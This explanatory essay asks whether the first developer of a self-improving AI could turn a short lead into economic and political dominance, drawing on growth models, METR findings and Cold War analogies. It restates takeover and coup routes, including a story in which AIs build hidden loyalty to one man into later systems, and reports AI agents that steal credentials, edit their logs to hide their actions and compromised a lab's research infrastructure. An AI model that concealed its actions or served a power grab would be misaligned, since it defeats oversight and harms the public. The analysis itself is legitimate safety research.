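# Concentration of wealth and power in the first developer of a self-improving AI, and whether regulation can constrain it

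## The scenario and the steps of its argument

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. Some writers argue that the first group to run such a loop could gain a large enough lead within months to dominate financial markets, then physical production, then politics, and that no law could stop it. That group, called the first developer or leader, is the company, state or other body that first has an AI able to do AI research without people. A follower is the next developer, or group of developers, behind it.

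The idea of machines that improve machines goes back to the 1960s. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now intend to hand as much of their research as they can to AI over about two years. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software.

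### From a research tool to a company nobody can check

Suppose a company trains a model that can do the whole job of its research staff, including thinking up an experiment, writing and running the code, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The company keeps the model off the market and runs thousands of copies on its own chips, day and night, to develop the next model. This is called internal deployment, which means a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not the public ever gets it. The next model is a better researcher than the last and takes less time to develop. After a few months, the company has systems far more capable than anything its competitors sell, and hardly anyone outside the company knows how large the gap is.

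The company then has some copies of its AI trade in financial markets, and it uses the profits to buy more chips. Investors who have seen a demonstration put in more money. The company buys up most of the world's AI chips, so that a rival who works out the method lacks the machines to use it. It then buys or builds factories, and its AI designs machines that make more machines. Ministries, banks and armed forces come to depend on its systems. By the time a regulator brings a case, rivals can no longer catch up, and the company has better legal advice than the state. Its lobbyists can also truthfully argue that breaking it up would wreck the economy, which makes confronting it too damaging for any government.

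Much of the middle of this story follows Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay is mainly about countries, but an appendix considers a single company that gets a monopoly on frontier AI and holds it by buying chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging rivals with cyberattacks. The company then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before somebody else automates AI research too. The essay rates this as plausible but unlikely, and less likely than a country doing the same, though a later note raises the odds somewhat. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, likewise argues that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, even if its AI never acts against its makers' wishes. She also notes that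 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are currently only a few months apart.

### Six premises

Told as a story, the argument runs together several claims that could fail separately. Written out, they are:

1. Self-improvement makes AI progress much faster.
2. Rivals cannot close the gap in time. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by copying, publication, trade, hiring or theft, is too slow to save them.
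3. The leader can turn its lead into money in financial markets. It can do so despite market impact, the price movement that a trader's own buying or selling causes, which reduces the profit on large trades.
4. The leader can turn its lead into control of physical production: factories, energy, raw materials, robots.
5. Economic dominance becomes political power.
6. Law cannot prevent this.

The argument starts with speed because all the later steps happen under time pressure. Most attention goes to a software intelligence explosion, a period in which the loop speeds up AI progress through better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this version is particularly worrying because it doesn't require building chip factories first, so progress could outpace society's ability to prepare.

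Such progress is often measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. Together, these make effective compute grow more than tenfold a year, so it doubles in under four months.

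The lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Its value depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lead gives the leader about 1.8 times as much as the follower. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would give it 8 times as much. This is why proponents can treat quite short leads as enormous, and in some versions of the argument a lead of only six months is enough. An eightfold advantage in effective compute might still not be enough to win a court case or a war.

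The conclusion depends on some of the six premises more than others. The leader does not need trading profits if investors will fund it anyway, or if it is a state that can raise taxes. It may not need the factories either. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups could seize power with AI, describes a shorter route in which the leader's systems hack into autonomous weapons that a country's armed forces already own. But the scenario mostly fails if rivals keep up or if the law can constrain the leader.

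### Where the idea comes from

The first premise comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats as the origin of the concept. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This reasoning does not depend on who owns the first such machine.

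Ownership of the AI, or at least the fate of the developers who fell behind, became a central subject in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and stays hidden until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

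Hanson thought history offered a fair test. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build such a set of mutually improving tools. In 1968 his team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became dominant, and it later lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that affect the winner's margin in a technological contest. Leaked information, dependence on other firms for supplies, and antitrust action shrink it. The margin grows when prior wins help a firm win again and when resources are easy to seize and defend.

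Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never did the research themselves. He argued that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. A system that contains its own means of production and researchers would not depend on others in this way. In one of his examples, simulated researchers run at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour's head start is worth about a year of work. He did not believe the details of that future, but used it to argue that races become less stable as the racers depend less on anyone else.

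Probably the most useful part of the exchange is Yudkowsky's division of technologies into three kinds of landscape. On a smooth one, no participant gets far ahead, even if none of them share their discoveries. On a steep one, the leader's advantage grows roughly like compound interest unless the participants trade discoveries. On one with cliffs, a participant can make a discovery that puts world domination within its reach, even if everyone has shared all their earlier discoveries. Yudkowsky put AI in the third group. Hanson answered that anyone who thinks AI is so different from every earlier technology needs a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one. The top companies are now a few months apart, which looks more like a smooth or steep landscape than one with cliffs, but none has yet closed the self-improvement loop, where Yudkowsky expected the cliff to be.

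The terms for the end state come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. One outcome Bostrom hoped a good singleton could avert was a state, an elite group or an individual gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to appropriate enormous resources. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), named for AI that far exceeds the best human minds, has a chapter on that kind of lead, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. Its holder has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the definition that Forethought quotes. The holder may not use the advantage, and a singleton is one possible result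 if it does.

Complete world domination would be very hard to achieve. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, participants considered a project with a budget of $1 billion that becomes 10,000 times as productive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give the project only a modest fraction of world output, and that a gain of 1,000 times would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. AI companies now spend many times $1 billion, so they would need a smaller productivity gain, but the comparison with militaries still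 applies.

A company could also fall well short of Bostrom's threshold and still be beyond its own government's control, which is all the scenario requires. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses a narrower term, decisive economic advantage, for competition in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer catch up.

### Wealth, monopoly and power

Accounts of the scenario often move from the company making a fortune, to having no competitors, to ruling, without distinguishing these conditions. Each can exist without the others.

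Wealth, monopoly and power over other people are different things. Someone who inherits a billion dollars and keeps it in index funds is wealthy, but she has no monopoly, and nobody outside her household has to obey her. A town's water company has a monopoly because households cannot switch to another set of pipes, but a regulator may hold its prices down so that it earns little, and the company cannot give people orders. An elected head of government has power over other people, including the power to raise taxes and send soldiers to war, but may own little more than a house and a pension.

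Wealth and a monopoly do not guarantee power over people. The Dutch company ASML is very rich and is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought cites it as a supplier whose progress even the United States would struggle to recreate. Yet the Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship those machines to China. So showing that the first developer would become rich, or even that it would have no competitors, does not show that it would escape this kind of government control. In the list above, the premise about financial markets concerns wealth, the one about production concerns something close to monopoly, and the fifth is the first to concern power over people.

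### Whose control, and why the AI has to obey

"The first developer" covers several parties with different interests. The company's owners are entitled to its profits. Its executives decide what instructions the models get, which may matter more. Its government can regulate the company, become its main customer, or take it over. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, thought any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would probably nationalise a private firm with such a lead.

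In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The total for routes that involve only the leader of an AI company is lower, about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. These numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model and have wide ranges, but it is plausible that routes involving a head of government are the larger risk.

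Executives matter more in this scenario than in ordinary business because AI systems, rather than people, would carry out their orders. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, leak or resign. *AI-enabled coups* argues that an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check. In its illustrative story, the head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with systems that obey only him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including the military's, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. He does this without owning a company or getting rich.

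This scenario requires an AI that obeys its developers. If the AI pursues its own aims, its developers gain nothing and the result is a takeover by AI, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists as a separate risk from a takeover by whoever controls the AI. Good had earlier set a similar condition, writing that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Developers cannot take obedience for granted. Piper describes current systems that steal credentials and edit their own logs to conceal what they did, sometimes without anyone asking them to.

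Obedience does not make the scenario safe, either. Shulman made this point about computer emulations of human brains, the kind of artificial worker that Hanson expected. People could go on living off their capital in such a world only if the emulations were obedient and controllable. But whoever controlled such a workforce could also use it to seize the world.

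## How fast an AI that does AI research could improve

An AI that took over a developer's research would speed up progress in two ways. The developer would suddenly have far more researchers, thinking much faster, which would cause a one-time jump in the pace of progress. After that, each improvement would also make the researchers better, so the next one might come sooner. Most of the disagreement over the first premise is about how much each improvement would help with the next, which determines whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down again.

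### A model of the software loop

Davidson and Houlden quantify both effects in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts on the day a developer first uses an AI that can replace its whole research staff. It replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. The developer gets no more chips after that day, and only software improves. Software here means everything except chips, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a finished model.

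Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. These do more research, which produces better software. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The model then works out how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

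The number r measures the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The number p measures how well research divides among many workers. If p were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. The real value is lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden use 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. At 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress only about 23% faster.

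Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1, meaning that doubling the total research effort makes the software more than twice as good. Because the software is also the workforce in this loop, the workforce then grows faster than research gets harder, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is less than 1, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays the same.

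Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured in this way, had recently been doubling every three months. Their median estimate is that full automation would make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take about 11 days.

Suppose r is 2.5 and p is 0.3. The exponent is 0.3 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.18, and 2 to the power of −0.18 is about 0.88, so each doubling takes 88% as long as the one before. The second takes 10 days and the third takes 9. After five doublings the pace has almost doubled. If r stayed at 2.5, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 97 days. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model has a ceiling. r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

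A loop that dies out can still give its owner a large burst of progress. Suppose r is 0.6 and p is still 0.3. The exponent is 0.3 × (1.67 − 1) = 0.2, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The second takes 13 days, the third takes 15 and the sixth takes 23. Even if the ceiling is too far away to matter, the developer is back to one doubling every three months after the first fifteen. But those fifteen took about 18 months, when they would have taken almost four years at the old pace.

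The median estimate of r is 1.2, which is between these cases and not close to either. At that value, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Almost all of the speed in this central case comes from the initial jump.

### Where the model's numbers come from

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

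| Input | Low | Median | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | Researchers' opinions and a simple formula |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | One measurement, then several adjustments |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | 6 | 11 | 16 | Mostly guesswork |
| Gain from parallel work (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

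The initial speed-up is based largely on AI researchers' estimates. Five researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they convert this average to 10 times for software alone. When the same five researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their average for software was 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden's model uses a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

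The estimate of r starts from a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double that to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because the stock of chips no longer grows, then to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy ideas that come with each larger scale of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software matures. These adjustments are so large compared with the final figure that the estimate could easily have ended up below 1.

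The weakest input is the estimate of how much more efficient training can become before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They widen that estimate for uncertainty, then add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a brain, such as studying far more material of much better quality. By comparison, the largest past gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years.

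With these inputs, the model gives about a 60% chance that the loop compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. For compression into four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace from chips and software combined, so software alone has to make six years' worth of its usual gains to count as three years of progress. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

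At the recent pace, a three-month lead means having about 1.8 times the follower's effective compute. The same lead would mean about 5.6 times if three years of progress fit into one, and more than 300 times if ten did. The claim that a short lead becomes overwhelming therefore depends mostly on the faster outcome, which is unlikely under the model.

### Chips, training time and harder ideas

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in this scenario 900 times as much labour has to share the same stock. The model treats labour and chips as partial substitutes. With the median inputs, and ignoring losses from duplicated work, 100 times as much labour produces 10 times as much research with the same chips. In the model, more labour always helps, though by less and less. But if each advance requires a certain number of large experiments, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for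 results. How far labour can substitute for chips is probably the most important disagreement about the model, and no experiment has tested it at anything like this scale.

Some evidence supports the optimists. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how the loop might play out, thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, though they were guessing, and about a much smaller change. Eth and Davidson, in their earlier essay for Forethought, reply that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them over time. Davidson and Houlden add that the most informative experiments are about as large as a full training run. Developers were never able to run more of these as their stock of chips grew, because training runs grew too, so past progress can't have depended on running more of them.

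Training time is easier to deal with. A new leading AI model takes about three months to train, which is hard to reconcile with software that doubles every 11 days. But a developer can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the AI more capable. In a variant of the model, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and each halving uses up one extra doubling of software. With r at 2.5, each doubling then takes 90% as long as the last, instead of 88%. None of the model's four main results changes by more than two percentage points. However, the time needed for training does make the fastest scenarios very unlikely, such as Bostrom's "fast takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

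The last of these objections is that ideas get harder to find. The model already allows for this through r, so the dispute is over how quickly it happens. The economists Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or roughly a year of recent growth in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several orders of magnitude.

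Historical evidence supports both sides. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They also cite a study of algorithms across computing, in which nearly half of the algorithm types barely improved over several decades. AI software has been one of the fast-improving fields, but researchers were also getting more chips every year, and nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without them.

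The model also assumes that nobody stops to check the results or make the systems safe, but developers sometimes do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in July the company found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it tightened security on its Astra model. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra for that kind of training fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a developer's research overall.

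### Why a software loop would concentrate power most

AI could take over the hardware side of AI development as well as the software side. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI designs better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and power plants that supply them. Davidson et al. expect AI to take over these jobs in that order, with software first because software research is entirely virtual and AI developers already have all the data on how they do it.

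| Loop | Longest delay | Chance that it alone can accelerate progress | Chance together with earlier loops | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a model | about 50% | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months, to print new chips | about 65% | about 75% | 6 more |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | about 80% | about 90% | 5 more |

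These are rough estimates that leave out regulation and conflict. The odds rise down the table because physical production has weaker diminishing returns than research. Doubling the number of robots can double how many new ones they build, as long as they have the raw materials, but twice as many researchers rarely produce twice as many good ideas.

The software loop is the least certain to accelerate, but it would concentrate power the most. A company that already owns the chips and has the best algorithms can run it without outside help. The chip technology loop needs ASML and firms such as TSMC, which makes most advanced chips. These firms and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands could demand a share of the gains or refuse to cooperate. The chip production loop also needs mines, construction firms and power stations in many countries, which would spread power even more widely.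 Davidson and colleagues think this loop would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

The first developer's position depends on how much AI can improve through software alone. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. The leader would still have a large advantage, but it would need suppliers again, and they would have time to react. In a second scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in making chips. The leader would then be much closer to a company that nobody can constrain. In a third, there is no software explosion, only a gradual industrial expansion that eventually becomes very fast.

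### What developers had measured by late 2026

No developer had closed the software loop by late 2026, but several had measured how much AI was already helping with their research. The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and test scores (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

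METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an internal index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

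The evidence for the speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. METR had no control group, because it could not compare Anthropic with the same company working without AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. This would be important evidence on whether limited chips and harder-to-find ideas will slow progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

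AI progress has accelerated before without such a loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. A single technique developed by human researchers can therefore more than double the pace for a while. METR's baseline includes a year of progress with reasoning models, so the doubling at Anthropic is not simply the same jump counted again. But another new technique could have caused part of the doubling.

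Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires research labour to speed up much more than twofold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities come from both algorithms and computing power, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

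This calculation uses the same assumption about labour and chips as the Davidson–Houlden model, so it can't confirm the model independently. But it does show how large gains in researchers' productivity can lead to smaller improvements in AI models. Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimated the productivity gain from the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Research output rose by less because coding is only part of research, but it more than doubled per researcher in every standard economic model Kwa tried. That result holds only if the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

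In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so the increase may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The success rate varied widely by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

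Deciding what to work on may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents produced. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said AI had helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and to limit the pace of progress. This is one reason to expect overall progress to grow more slowly than the number of agents or lines of code.

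Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026. A month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview, so it doesn't overturn the October finding, although things may have changed in between. The difference from Anthropic may also be partly due to how each company measures progress.

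### What developers and forecasters expect

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

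In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a well-informed forecast and should not count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

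Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some earlier forecasts were too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Compounding requires r to be above 1, and a year at twice the old pace does not establish that, because a one-off jump that later fades would start in much the same way. Even a further rise in 2027 would be hard to interpret. Anthropic estimates, partly from ratings by its model Claude, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Handing over the rest could speed up progress again even if r is below 1, so the evidence may stay ambiguous until AI does nearly all of the research.

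## Whether a six-month lead is enough

The second premise is that the first developer's rivals stay behind, since faster progress makes it dominant only if they do. In the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) claimed that being six months ahead of the competition in superintelligent AI would mean being 500,000 years ahead, "at a minimum".

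*Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) reports the argument that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so an AI no smarter than a team of university researchers would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week. At that rate, it would do about 500,000 years of their work in six months.

This treats research as if it were only thinking. Training runs and building chip factories don't go faster just because someone thinks faster. To a mind a million times faster than a person's, a three-month training run would feel like 250,000 years.

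A million is also too high for the speed of thought itself, because an AI needs an enormous number of circuit operations for each thought. Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 30 in their model. With their median inputs, even a millionfold increase in research labour would make software progress only about 63 times as fast, so six months would be worth about 32 years of progress. This calculation applies their formula far outside the range it was built for, but it suggests how much Harris's figure depends on ignoring everything except speed of thought.

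Harris's comparison also assumes that competitors have no similar AI for the whole six months. A real follower would have its own AI, roughly as good as the leader's was six months earlier.

### What six months would be worth

A better calculation uses effective compute, which grows about tenfold a year at the recent pace. If both developers follow the same path, one behind the other, the leader's advantage is:

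advantage = 10^(lead in years × years of progress per calendar year)

At the recent pace of about tenfold growth a year, a six-month lead gives the leader about 3 times the follower's effective compute. If AI compresses three years of progress into one, six months contain a year and a half of progress, and the leader has about 32 times as much. If AI compresses ten years into one, which is much less likely in Davidson and Houlden's model, the leader has 100,000 times as much.

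A threefold advantage is the usual difference between leading models released six months apart. Customers notice it, but it has never let one company dominate another. A 100,000-fold advantage corresponds to five years of recent progress, which is roughly the difference between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which struggled with arithmetic, and the leading models of 2025. A company that far ahead of everyone else could plausibly do things that its rivals could neither copy nor understand.

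A lead's value also depends on when it occurs, because the pace of progress would probably change during the race. Bostrom gave an example with a six-month lead in *Superintelligence*. Two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. For the first nine months, people and outside research contribute most of the progress. In the last three months, the AI contributes most of it, and progress becomes very fast. When the leader finishes after twelve months, it is far ahead, because the follower is only six months in and still three months away from the fast part.

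But the follower in this example also finishes, six months later, unless somebody stops it. If both projects reach the same limit, the leader's advantage disappears.

Suppose software reaches its ceiling after a thousandfold improvement, as in one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios. A leader making ten years of progress a year reaches that ceiling in less than four months. A follower six months behind has not started by then, so the leader is about 1,000 times ahead, though it never gets to 100,000. The follower's own loop then starts and reaches the same ceiling before the end of the tenth month, leaving the leader with no software advantage.

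To keep its advantage, the leader therefore has to use its lead to obtain something that a follower cannot get just by improving its software. It could buy up chips, build factories, win control of a government or sabotage the follower's project. In his scenario, Bostrom assumes that the leader would use the time to disable its competitors. A leader that spent six months testing its models and writing papers would end up roughly where it started relative to everyone else.

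### How long past leads lasted

Bostrom compared six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important during the Cold War. The gaps between the first country and the second were approximately:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
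| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

Three of these gaps lasted four months or less, and the other three lasted at least three years. A six-month lead would be ordinary by this standard. Bostrom concluded that two projects are very unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if takeoff lasts only days or weeks, and very likely to do so if it lasts many years. If takeoff lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

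These races all needed large amounts of hardware, so they may be a poor guide to software. Of Bostrom's examples, the closest to AI is public-key cryptography. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Academics published its two most important methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s and told nobody. A small group can evidently keep a valuable mathematical idea secret for years, although doing so did not make Britain noticeably more powerful.

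The atomic bomb is harder to dismiss. Shulman (2011) notes that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and that two of the followers had help, since Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman argues that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, gaps like these would let the leading power make its monopoly permanent, and that doing so could take far fewer lives and resources than preserving the US nuclear monopoly would have.

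The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. One participant in KatjaGrace's reading group thought that attacking Soviet cities with the first few bombs, and then with more as factories produced them, could have led to world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that any small group inside the American government would have found it hard to take over the world this way, even if the country as a whole could have.

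These cases show that leads of months or years are common among well-funded competitors, but not that such leads are usually decisive. The most dramatic one was not. Those who think a six-month lead would be enough have to argue that faster progress would make it decisive.

### Whether gradual progress could also be decisive

Many people expect AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, spread across many companies and countries, with no sudden software explosion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could still get far enough ahead to take over the world in such a future. He put the chance at 30% or more.

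He argued from military history that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the rest of the world in 1910, so a 30-year lead would have been enough at the pace of the industrial era. At 10 to 100 times that pace, the same progress would take between three years and about four months, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar comparison in Situational Awareness. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

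Kokotajlo also argued that the leader can stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. It then knows more than any single competitor, which helps it make new discoveries faster.

The historical comparison has two problems. Germany's tanks of 1939 needed more fuel and better steel than the economy of 1910 could have supplied, so the invasion might have stopped when the tanks ran out of fuel. The 30-year figure also comes from countries that already had a sizeable share of the world's people and factories. A company with a tiny share would need a much longer lead to overpower the rest.

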